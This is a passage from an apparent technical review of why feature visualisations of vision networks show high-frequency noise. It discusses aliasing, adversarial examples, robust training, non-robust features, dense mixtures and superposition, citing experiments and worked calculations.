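High-frequency patterns in the gradient affect a visualisation only if they remain in the image, and several experiments suggest that they do when nothing suppresses them. Odena and colleagues ran DeepDream twice, once with the image in a fixed position and once with a different shift at every step. The fixed version had severe artefacts, and the shifted version had fewer. A pattern that alternates at every pixel changes sign when the image moves by one pixel, so random shifts like those in the standard recipe cancel it.

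In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images and learns from the input gradient of a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones. The generated images had strong patterns that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator began with a strided convolution, but very mild ones when it began with an ordinary convolution.

Herdt and colleagues (2023) used gradient descent without an image prior to reconstruct an image from its hidden-layer activations in two untrained ResNet34s. One was a normal ResNet34, and the other downsampled by smooth interpolation. The normal network gave a visibly noisier reconstruction. Since neither network was trained, the difference must come from the architecture.

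Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, used a trained VGG network to synthesise sequences of images leading from a photograph to a slightly shifted, rotated or enlarged copy. Each sequence followed the shortest route through the activations of the third pooling layer. The images had conspicuous artefacts. Most of the artefacts disappeared when Hénaff and Simoncelli replaced max pooling with a version that blurs before it downsamples.

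### Why the noisy image activates the unit

This explains how noise gets into an image, but not why the finished visualisation activates its unit so strongly. If the high-frequency patterns were only errors in the gradient, adding them should not increase the activation.

But the gradient in the 2 × 2 example is correct, even though the checkerboard looks like an artefact. The layer is linear, so the image of a given norm that it responds to most is its own kernel repeated across the grid, which forms the checkerboard. That image produces a total output of 256, while an image of ones, which has the same norm, produces only 128.

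In deeper networks, subsampling can also make fine patterns indistinguishable from coarse ones, which is called aliasing. If a grating repeats 100 times across a 224-pixel image, keeping every second pixel leaves 112 samples, which can represent at most 56 repeats. The samples are then identical to those of a grating that repeats 112 − 100 = 12 times. Later layers receive the same values from both gratings, so a pattern that looks like fine noise to a person could supply the broad stripes that activate a deep unit.

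*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) demonstrates this with a toy system that measures horizontal changes in brightness and skips every other pixel. Adding a high-frequency pattern too faint for people to notice completely changed the output. The pattern controls the pixels that the system keeps, and the discarded pixels can take whatever values make the change hard to see.

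A convolution can prevent aliasing by blurring away fine patterns before the downsampling step, and networks could in principle learn to do this. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba show that rectifier units can also cause aliasing, even without downsampling. Still, aliasing explains strong activations better than gradient noise does, because it concerns how the network responds to an image and not just how the search finds one.

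### Vision transformers and the deepest layers

Muzellec and colleagues describe vision transformers as having neither max pooling nor striding. This is true of the layers after the first. The first step of a model such as ViT-B/16, however, cuts the image into 14 × 14 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and applies the same filters to each, which amounts to a convolution with a width and stride of 16. The input gradient for patch p is

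Σⱼ gₚⱼ eⱼ,

where eⱼ is filter j, viewed as a 16 × 16 picture, and gₚⱼ is the gradient with respect to that filter's output at patch p. If neighbouring patches have similar values of g, the same tile repeats every 16 pixels, just as the kernel repeated every two in the small example.

Every pixel belongs to exactly one patch, though, so none are skipped. Dividing the image into patches can therefore produce a repeating grid with visible seams, but it produces speckle only if the learned filters themselves contain fine detail. The grid would appear in the frequency spectrum as peaks at multiples of 14 cycles per image, and random shifts should weaken it. Fel and colleagues describe a broader excess of high frequencies in the transformer's visualisations, which the patches alone probably do not explain.

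Muzellec and colleagues suggest that a different phenomenon may be at work in the transformer. Filtering the gradient raised the faithfulness score of the simplest saliency map (a measure of whether it picks out the pixels that affect the prediction) from 0.18 to 0.28 for ResNet50, but only from 0.09 to 0.10 for the transformer.

VGG has five max pooling layers, and Muzellec and colleagues found its gradient full of high frequencies, yet Fel and colleagues saw no excess of high frequencies in its visualisations. The standard recipe may suppress these patterns well enough in VGG. If so, some other difference between networks must explain why it fails elsewhere.

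Downsampling also does not explain well why image quality rises and then falls through GoogLeNet. The images become much richer after the max pooling step between layers 3b and 4a, but harder to read after the one between 4e and 5a. They also change a great deal between 4a and 4e, where the network does no downsampling.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) provides the most direct test of the deepest layers. A model metamer is a synthetic image, optimised from noise, that produces nearly the same activations in a layer as a given photograph. Twenty participants tried to sort metamers into 16 categories such as "dog" and "chair". The metamers came from the standard AlexNet and from a version designed to reduce aliasing. Metamers from the modified network's intermediate layers were far easier to recognise than the standard network's,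 but those from its final layers were not much easier.

Adversarial training, by contrast, made late-layer metamers more recognisable without changing the architecture. Metamers match a whole layer's response to a photograph, whereas feature visualisation maximises one unit's activation, so the two could fail for different reasons. But if downsampling were the main reason deep layers stop showing recognisable objects, the modified AlexNet's late-layer metamers should have been much more recognisable.

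## Are the high-frequency patterns adversarial examples?

The effect of adversarial training on metamers suggests that the noise in a visualisation is related to how sensitive a network is to small changes in its input. Zhu and Cangelosi go further and call high-frequency noise in visualisations an adversarial artefact. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also associates this noise with a network's sensitivity to adversarial examples.

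### The same climb from two starting points

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a photograph x₀ as an ostrich. The attacker looks for a small change δ that raises the ostrich logit S_t as much as possible:

maximise S_t(x₀ + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An attacker can change the image by a perturbation δ of length at most ε. The usual method, projected gradient descent, takes a step along the input gradient, shrinks δ back to length ε if it has become longer, and repeats. Feature visualisation takes the same kind of step, but it starts from noise and doesn't limit how far the image can move from its starting point.

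For a linear unit, the attack and the visualisation produce the same picture except for contrast. The best change within the attack's budget is ε w / ‖w‖, which, like the visualisation, is a rescaled copy of the unit's weights.

An attacker's pattern can be very faint. For example, suppose an image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and a unit's weights are all either +0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every value by 1/255, a single brightness level, in the direction of its weight raises the output by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Shifts of the same size in random directions would typically change the output by only 0.015. If the signs of the weights form no visible pattern, a person could not tell the two changes apart.

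In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so the attack and the visualisation can end up with different patterns. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless describe both as early results of activation maximisation. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and others started from photographs and obtained adversarial examples, such as the school bus that the network classified as an ostrich. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from noise and obtained "fooling" images that networks classified with high confidence, of the same kind as the static-like bell pepper.

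Calling the noise adversarial is more than relabelling, because it leads to a new prediction. If a network resists adversarial examples, plain gradient ascent on its units should produce recognisable images, even without an image prior.

### Plain gradient ascent on robust networks

Adversarial training makes a network robust by training it on the most damaging changes within a budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

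Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and the loss L is large when the network gets the label wrong. For each batch of photographs, the algorithm searches for the δ that most increases the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photographs.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the input gradients of standard and robust networks. The researchers used handwritten digits, small photographs and Restricted ImageNet, which merges related ImageNet classes into broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping for display.

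Tsipras and colleagues then altered photographs with a much larger budget than they had used in training. For one ResNet-50 trained on Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 1, they allowed changes of up to 40. The photographs altered for the standard network looked like noisy versions of the originals. Those altered for the robust network often looked like members of another class.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested feature visualisation itself in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They compared standard ResNet-50s with ResNet-50s trained against adversarial changes to the images. Each change had a budget of 3, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels if the change is spread evenly over the image. The training algorithm searched for each worst change in seven steps.

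| Training images | Network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack with a budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Robust | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Robust | 57.9% | 35.2% |

Engstrom and colleagues maximised units in the last layer before the logits, which correspond to GoogLeNet's averaged 5b channels. They ran 200 steps of plain gradient ascent in pixel space, starting from noise or photographs. They nominally limited each image to a distance of 1,000 from its starting point, but the limit had no effect because two images of this size can be at most 388 apart.

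With the standard network, the activation rose easily, but the images looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns. With the robust network, the same procedure produced recognisable features, such as stripes and red limbs. A given unit produced the same feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

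Engstrom and colleagues judged these images by eye, but they also made a measurement that doesn't depend on visual judgement. They took two photographs and altered the first so that its last-layer activations approached those of the second. With the standard network, the activations came close to the target while the first photograph hardly changed. With the robust network, they stayed far from the target until the allowed change was much larger than the limit of 3 used in training. Robust training therefore also affected how the network responded to changes much larger than those it covered. It removed many of the ways gradient ascent could reach a set of activations through small changes that don't form a recognisable object.

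Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images by maximising the score of a target class on a robust ResNet-50 for 60 steps. On ImageNet, the images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 332 for real training photographs. This score is high when a second classifier's predictions for the images are confident and varied. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better).

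Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that their images are "essentially adversarial examples", which often fool other networks, including the one that computes the Inception Score. An image can thus be adversarial in how it was made and still look like its class. The starting images also helped, because each came from a blurred statistical model of photographs of the class, which already supplies typical colours and a rough layout.

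### Why pooling cannot be the whole cause

The standard and robust networks have the same layers, including max pooling and strided convolutions, which spread the gradient unevenly across the pixels. The robust network's visualisations aren't noisy, so these layers are not enough to produce images full of high-frequency patterns whatever the weights.

Adversarial training acts on the weights. For a small budget, the worst loss within reach of a photograph is approximately

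L(x) + ε‖∇L‖,

because the most damaging change points along the gradient. Training on that change therefore penalises long gradients. Since ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the energy at low and high frequencies, the penalty applies to both, and the network keeps only the sensitivity that helps enough with classification. The kernels it learns may therefore cancel much of the alternation that a strided layer introduces.

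Downsampling may still make gradients noisy by default, since ordinary training barely changed the frequency profile of a ResNet-50. Adversarial training probably changes it more. Measuring the slope of power against frequency at each layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 would test this.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that adversarial examples for robust networks contain less high-frequency content than those for standard networks, though still more than natural images. They also contain more low- and middle-frequency content than those for standard networks. Robust training therefore shifts the patterns that affect a network towards coarser scales but does not eliminate the fine ones.

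Changing the filters can also have the reverse effect and make a network more robust. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025), smoothing the networks' random filters made the trained networks significantly more resistant to attack. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a network trained by a distillation method that favours edges. Its first-layer filters were smoother than those of an ordinary network, and it better resisted both high-frequency noise and very small attacks. Neither result involves feature visualisation, but both make it harder to treat a network's filters and its adversarial sensitivity as competing explanations for the high-frequency patterns.

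### A robust network has different units

The main weakness of these comparisons is that they visualise different units. Unit 400 in a robust ResNet-50 is not a cleaned-up version of unit 400 in a standard one, because the two networks learned separately. Tsipras and colleagues argue that they learn fundamentally different features. A clear picture of stripes from the robust network therefore doesn't show that noise was hiding a stripe detector in the standard network, where the unit may respond to a pattern that has no name.

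Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as a prior on features. People ignore small pixel changes, so training a network to ignore them pushes it towards features that people can see. Engstrom and colleagues argue that this is better than an image prior, which makes it hard to know which parts of the picture come from the network. But robust training has a similar problem, because it builds the preference for visible features into the network. It can therefore produce a network that is easier to interpret but reveals little about the original, non-robust one.

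Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, note that visualisations of standard vision networks are often hard to parse. They therefore show visualisations from adversarially trained networks in the main part of the paper and put those from standard networks in an appendix. Someone who wants to debug a standard network still needs visualisations of that network, even though they are harder to interpret.

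Robust networks are also less accurate. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 was 18 percentage points less accurate than the standard one. Perhaps visualisations of its units are easy to recognise only because the network no longer makes fine distinctions. The Restricted ImageNet results count against this, because accuracy fell by less than 6 points and the visualisations improved in much the same way. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained on small adversarial perturbations, that retains high accuracy and can still synthesise images.

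The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable either. Tsipras and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness trade off in a simple artificial task, but *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that this trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. In the benchmark datasets it examines, images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. A robust network that matched a standard one in accuracy would make a much better comparison, although its units would still differ from the standard network's.

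### What kind of robustness is needed?

Researchers say that a network has perceptually aligned gradients if following its input gradient changes an image in ways that people associate with the target class. These gradients do not depend on adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, obtained them through randomised smoothing, which replaces a network f by its average over noisy copies of the image:

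f̂(x) = average of f(x + u), where u is random noise with standard deviation σ.

They used a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with added noise, and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. After 300 steps of gradient ascent, the images resembled the target class. With little noise (a small σ), features of the class appeared scattered over the image, while more noise tended to produce a single object.

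This test is less clean than Engstrom and colleagues', because smoothing changes the visualisation method as well as the network. With smoothing, a fine pattern has to survive many random disturbances, much as it has to survive random shifts in the standard recipe. Using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 made the images only slightly less developed, but averaging could still have an effect, because each step draws new noise and the image accumulates the results.

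The images Kaur and colleagues synthesised also often lacked global coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. Robustness can thus remove the speckle without making the whole image coherent.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose a more precise account. They model natural images as a curved surface, or manifold, that occupies a small part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. Any change to a photograph has a part along the surface, which leads to other natural-looking images, and a part at right angles to it. A network is off-manifold robust if changes at right angles to the surface affect its output relatively little.

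The connection with gradients follows in a few lines. Write the gradient as g_on + g_off, its parts along the surface and at right angles to it. Small random noise of standard deviation σ changes the output by an average squared amount of about σ²‖∇f‖². If we keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, the figure is σ²‖g_off‖². The ratio of the two is

‖g_off‖² / (‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖²),

which is also the share of the gradient's energy that points away from natural images. For small noise, being off-manifold robust and having a gradient that lies along the surface are therefore the same property. If g_on has length 3 and g_off has length 4, the share is 16/25, or 64%. Reducing g_off to length 1 lowers it to 10%.

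Robust training penalises both parts, but the network needs g_on to tell classes apart, whereas it can lose g_off with little loss of accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues argue this but don't prove it. They tested it on ResNet-18s trained to different levels of robustness on small photographs, estimating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As robustness increased, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed about the same. With still more robust training, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

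They also measured alignment numerically, by comparing each network's gradients with the directions in which a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) would change the image to make it more natural. Alignment rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. They found the same pattern on a low-resolution version of ImageNet. More robustness is therefore not always better for visualisation, since a network whose output barely responds to changes in the image has no useful gradient to follow.

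High-frequency patterns are mostly off-manifold, because photographs contain little high-frequency energy. But natural images do contain some high frequencies, for example at sharp edges, and an off-manifold image can have few of them, like a smooth image of three dog snouts in a cloud. Off-manifold sensitivity could therefore help produce collages as well as speckle. However, the experiments measured gradients at photographs, and when a visualisation starts from noise, much of the optimisation happens far from any photograph.

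Aligned gradients can also produce robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers without adversarial examples, adding a penalty of 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between the network's gradient for a class and a target direction for that class. The simplest targets pointed from the training image towards another image, such as the average photograph of the class, but the best targets came from a diffusion model.

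On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified no attacked images correctly. Training with targets that pointed to class averages raised its accuracy to 47%, and training with diffusion-model targets raised it to 55%. Adversarial training reached 61%. Strengthening the penalty made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust, which is good evidence that the two properties are closely linked and not just separate results of the same training method.

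Aligned gradients evidently do not require a less accurate network. Training a vision transformer with diffusion-model targets raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 85.8% on ordinary photographs and from under 1% to 61% on attacked ones. But Ganz and colleagues trained this transformer from scratch on a small dataset, where the extra penalty may have helped by preventing overfitting, and the diffusion model had itself learned what natural images look like.

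### Recognisable images without a robust network

Fort and Whitaker (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, keeping an ordinary network and changing the method. They used CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of 512 numbers, and they adjusted the image to make the lists more similar. Because small pixel changes easily mislead CLIP, they expected plain gradient ascent to produce adversarial noise, which it did.

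Direct ascent synthesis writes the image as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize(Pᵣ) ),

where Pᵣ is a small picture of r × r pixels, r runs from 1 to 224, and the tanh function keeps pixel values in range. Gradient ascent adjusts all these pictures together. The method also shifts the image randomly by up to 56 pixels and adds noise to it. Fort and Whitaker needed only 100 steps to produce recognisable volcanoes and winter streets, and the images had nearly the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs.

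To see why the layers help, suppose that resizing simply copies each value into a block of pixels. A value in the 7 × 7 picture then controls 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If every pixel in the block has gradient g, one step changes the value, and therefore the whole block, by 1,024ηg, where η is the step size. If the gradients alternate between g and −g like a checkerboard, they cancel and the value doesn't change. Only the finest picture can hold a checkerboard, and each of its pixels changes by only ηg in size. The standard recipe also favours coarse patterns, but its optimiser, Adam, removes much of the advantage they have. Fort and Whitaker used plain gradient steps, which preserve it.

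In their comparison of simpler versions, random changes to the image and the use of several CLIP networks together gave the pictures some structure, but only adding the layers made them coherent. The layers were not enough without the random changes either. A single CLIP network was sufficient, although some were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason.

An ordinary network can therefore give a high score both to images that look like noise and to images that look like volcanoes. Fort and Whitaker argue that both kinds lie in the region of images that match a caption, and that the search method determines which kind one finds. If so, noise from plain gradient ascent is poor evidence that a network has learned nothing recognisable. A clear picture from direct ascent synthesis is also weaker evidence that a network has learned something recognisable than one from plain ascent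 on a robust network, because direct ascent synthesis favours the coarse structure of photographs.

The result also does not carry over directly to single units in deep layers. A caption describes a whole scene, much as a class logit represents a whole category, whereas a hidden unit may respond to a fragment or to several unrelated things. Even with captions, the layers did not solve every composition problem. For one set of images, Fort and Whitaker also pushed the search away from the phrase "multiple exposure" to stop it from stacking several images.

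## Why does training leave units sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people?

An ordinary network responds strongly to some images that look like noise, although nothing in its training photographs looks like that. There are three main theories of why:

- Photographs contain faint patterns that help to classify them, and the network learns these along with the visible ones.
- Gradient descent leaves a small residue of many other features in each unit's weights.
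- The network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activate one another.

If the noise in a visualisation consists of useful faint patterns, an image prior that removes it hides part of what the unit detects. Removing the noise loses little if it is a residue or a side effect of overlap.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if

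average of y · f(x) > 0,

so that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker changes every image in the most damaging way the budget allows:

average of min y · f(x + δ) > 0, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it does not favour features that people can see.

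To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs.
2. For each training photograph, choose a new class, and alter the photograph slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered photograph with the new class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

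The alterations are so small that a person still sees the original object. In one version of the experiment, the new class was chosen at random. In another, a fixed rule moved each class to the next one on the list, so every dog, for example, was labelled "frog".

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
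| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels moved by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned to call anything dog-shaped a frog would get ordinary dogs wrong. Gabriel Goh found that the alterations add traces of visible features, which could explain a little of the accuracy with random labels. The fixed rule addresses this objection because it makes the visible features point to the wrong class, and the network still learned to classify ordinary photographs.

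Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is closer to feature visualisation. For each CIFAR-10 training photograph, they started from noise and synthesised an image that produced similar last-layer activations in an ordinary network. The results did not resemble the photographs, but a new network trained on them classified 46% of ordinary test photographs correctly. An image that looks meaningless can therefore contain considerable information about the original photograph's subject. However, these images match a whole layer's activations, and the noise in an image that maximises a single unit may be less informative.

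Ilyas and colleagues conclude that image priors hide features that ordinary networks use. They argue that as long as a network relies on features people cannot see, no explanation of it can be both readable and faithful.

Their theory does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful about ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. The noise in a visualisation could come from these blind spots or from the patterns their theory describes. Training a new network on noisy visualisations and testing it on photographs would help to tell which.

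### Classifying photographs by their fine detail

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows that high frequencies contain enough information to classify many photographs. The researchers trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on photographs filtered to leave only fine detail, which was nearly invisible to people until it was amplified for display. The classifiers still chose the right class out of 1,000 more than 50% of the time, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With the opposite filter, which left little more than blobs of colour, they were right over 30% of the time.

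Yin and colleagues also tested networks trained on ordinary photographs, which might ignore fine detail because easier information is available. They added one grating at a time to photographs, always with the same norm, and found that the networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly reduced the sensitivity to high frequencies but slightly increased the sensitivity to the lowest ones.

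However, meaningless patterns can also be coarse. Adversarial changes for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread evenly over all frequencies. They look like speckle because photographs contain so little high-frequency energy. Yin and colleagues expect that an attacker limited to low frequencies would also succeed easily. An image prior that suppresses fine detail could therefore leave coarser patterns that mean just as little to people.

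The adversarial changes for the adversarially trained network had a frequency profile similar to that of natural images. Yin and colleagues note that the standard feature visualisation recipe also favours low frequencies, and suggest that the gradients of robust networks may look meaningful for the same reason.

### Dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, look for the cause in how gradient descent builds up a unit's weights. They assume that every image is a sum of a few features plus noise:

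x = Mz + ξ

The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M are the features, which have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The vector z holds the strength of each feature, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d features are present in any one image, where k is less than √d. The correct label y is the sign of w* · z, a weighted sum of the feature strengths in which every feature has roughly equal weight.

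Ideally, each unit would detect one feature, with weights w = M_j. To see why gradient descent does something else, consider the direction that combines all the features according to their votes:

Mw* = Σⱼ w*ⱼ Mⱼ.

Leaving noise aside, an image's component along this direction is w* · z. Since the label is the sign of that same number, y(w* · z) is never negative. Each training example that activates the unit therefore pushes its weights slightly towards Mw*, and no example pushes them back. The weights end up as approximately

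w ≈ Mⱼ + c Σᵢ≠ⱼ w*ᵢ Mᵢ, where c is of the order of k/d.

The second term, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains almost every feature, each with a tiny weight. An ordinary image contains few of these features, so the mixture hardly affects the output and training does little to remove it.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove the following for two-layer networks of rectifier units on this kind of data:

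- Ordinary training produces a network that classifies almost all new images correctly but fails on almost all of them under a small attack. Neither unlimited data nor much longer training helps.
- A change along Mw* fools the network whatever its random starting weights were, so the same attack works on separately trained networks.
- Further training on adversarial examples makes the network robust while changing its weights only slightly.

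### A worked example

Suppose that there are 10,000 features and that a linear unit has the weights

w = M₁ + 0.02 × (M₂ + M₃ + … + M₁₀₀₀₀).

A photograph contains M₁ at strength 1 and 25 other features at strength 0.2, each with a random sign. M₁ contributes 1 to the response. Each of the others adds or subtracts 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and 25 random signs typically add up to about plus or minus 5, so together they change the response by about 0.02. Anyone who studied this unit with photographs would conclude that it detects M₁.

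The best image of a fixed norm is a rescaled copy of w. The energy of w is

1 + 9,999 × 0.02² ≈ 1 + 4 = 5,

so the mixture takes 80% of the image's energy. If the norm is 1, this image produces a response of √5, or about 2.24, while an image of M₁ alone produces only 1. The search has found the right answer, but it shows mostly things that hardly affect the unit on photographs. Photographs contain a few features at a time, whereas the search can add all 10,000 at once, with each of the extra ones at a strength below 0.01.

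The weight of 0.02 is high compared with k/d, which is 0.0026 with 26 features present. The theorem does not fix the exact constant, but if we use k/d as the weight, the mixture accounts for only 6% of the energy, and a visualisation would show M₁ quite clearly.

A mixture that is negligible in one layer could dominate the visualisations of a later one. Suppose that a unit in the next layer adds up 100 such units, which have different main features but share the same mixture. Each main feature comes mostly from one unit, but the mixture comes from all 100, so the 9,900 remaining features have a weight of 100 × 0.0026 = 0.26 each. Together they account for 81% of the energy. This calculation ignores the thresholds that switch many units off, and Allen-Zhu and Li's proofs do not cover deeper networks.

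### Deep units under ordinary and robust training

Allen-Zhu and Li also visualised units in layers 15, 25 and 29 of ResNet-34s trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,000 steps of plain gradient ascent with a slight pull towards grey. As Engstrom and colleagues had found with ResNet-50, only the adversarially trained network's images were visually meaningful. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the difference to dense mixtures, which make a visualisation hard to interpret because they don't look like anything recognisable.

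This comparison has the usual weakness that the two networks have different units. Another of their experiments largely avoids it:

1. Train a ResNet-34 on adversarial examples.
2. Choose a layer, freeze all the layers below it, and reset the chosen layer and everything above it to random weights.
3. Train the reset layers on ordinary photographs.
4. Continue training them on adversarial examples.

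Step 4 starts from the weights that step 3 produced, so we can follow the same unit across both steps. Allen-Zhu and Li did this for nine layers between layer 9 and layer 29, and report that adversarial training made the images purer even in deep layers. In one example, a car mixed with other patterns became a plain car.

The frozen layers are the same in both sets of images, so the difference must come from the retrained layers. After step 3, the network also misclassified every attacked image, so robust lower layers do not protect a network whose upper layers have had only ordinary training.

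According to Allen-Zhu and Li, adversarial training leaves most units with weights close to their earlier ones, with a cosine similarity of, for example, 0.8 or more. Even at 0.8, 36% of the old weights' squared length lies outside the direction of the new ones, which leaves room for a substantial mixture. However, the experiment favours small changes, because Allen-Zhu and Li stopped step 4 once accuracy matched the original robust network's, to keep units from drifting too far or even swapping places.

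Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove a related result in which the mixture makes up most of each unit's weights. Their data have d dimensions and form k clusters whose centres are at right angles to one another. The labels give only which of two broad groups a cluster belongs to. Gradient descent makes each unit's weights an average of many cluster centres, rather than giving each cluster its own unit. A change of size about √(d/k) is then enough to fool the network. A network with separate units for the clusters would resist changes of up to about √d, which is ten times as large when there are 100 clusters.

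Li and colleagues proved that a network given labels for the individual clusters learns separate features and becomes as robust as possible. Visualising a unit that averages features would produce a blend of several subjects, more like a collage than speckle. If such averaging contributes to the collages in GoogLeNet's module 5b, training on finer categories should make them clearer.

### Superposition

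Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, so that their directions cannot all be at right angles. Let v₁ be the direction of a target feature and vᵢ the directions of the others, all of length 1. If the features are present with strengths a₁ and aᵢ, a linear reading of the target gives

a₁ + Σᵢ≠₁ aᵢ (v₁ · vᵢ).

Other features interfere with a unit's reading of its target feature by an amount equal to the sum of their strengths, each multiplied by its overlap with the target. Suppose 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.1. A photograph that activates four of them at strength 0.5 adds 0.2 to the reading, which the network can cancel with a threshold. A synthetic image that activates all 200 at strength 0.1 adds 2, even if the target is absent. Gradient ascent can therefore raise an activation by adding traces of many unrelated features.

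*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) measured vulnerability to adversarial examples in small networks that compress a set of features and then reconstruct them. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper makes only tentative claims about how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used similar networks, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. When each feature occurred more rarely, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the networks store fewer features. In the pair of networks that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

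No method exists for setting the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis relied on indirect evidence from ResNet18. They trained sparse autoencoders on an ordinary version and on versions with different degrees of robustness. The more robust the network, the better an autoencoder reconstructed its activations from a given number of active features, as one would expect if fewer features overlapped.

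They also found that adversarial examples activate more autoencoder features than photographs do. With a multi-step attack, the number rose from 126 to 351 in the last stage, but only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4 in earlier stages. If feature visualisation also activates more features, mostly in the last stage, this could help explain why it works worst in the deepest layers. But an autoencoder trained on photographs may also need more features for adversarial examples simply because their activations differ from those it was trained on.

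In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the overlap directly in an artificial task. Each input number was evidence for one of k classes, and the network had to compress the input into m dimensions and then name the class with the most evidence. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded when m equalled k, but accuracy under attack fell steadily as k increased with m fixed.

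The attacks on the compressed networks also closely matched the direction that Stevinson and colleagues had calculated (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the calculated direction is the gradient, which an attack will follow whether or not the features overlap.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class outputs, and tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the logits of unrelated classes. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so not all attacks depend on overlap between class directions. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not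 necessary.

### Which results separate the theories?

The theories lead to different expectations about the noise in a visualisation:

| Theory | What the noise should consist of | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | Patterns that help to classify photographs | Training images without those patterns |
| Dense mixtures | Much the same mixture in many units of a layer | A small correction to each unit's weights |
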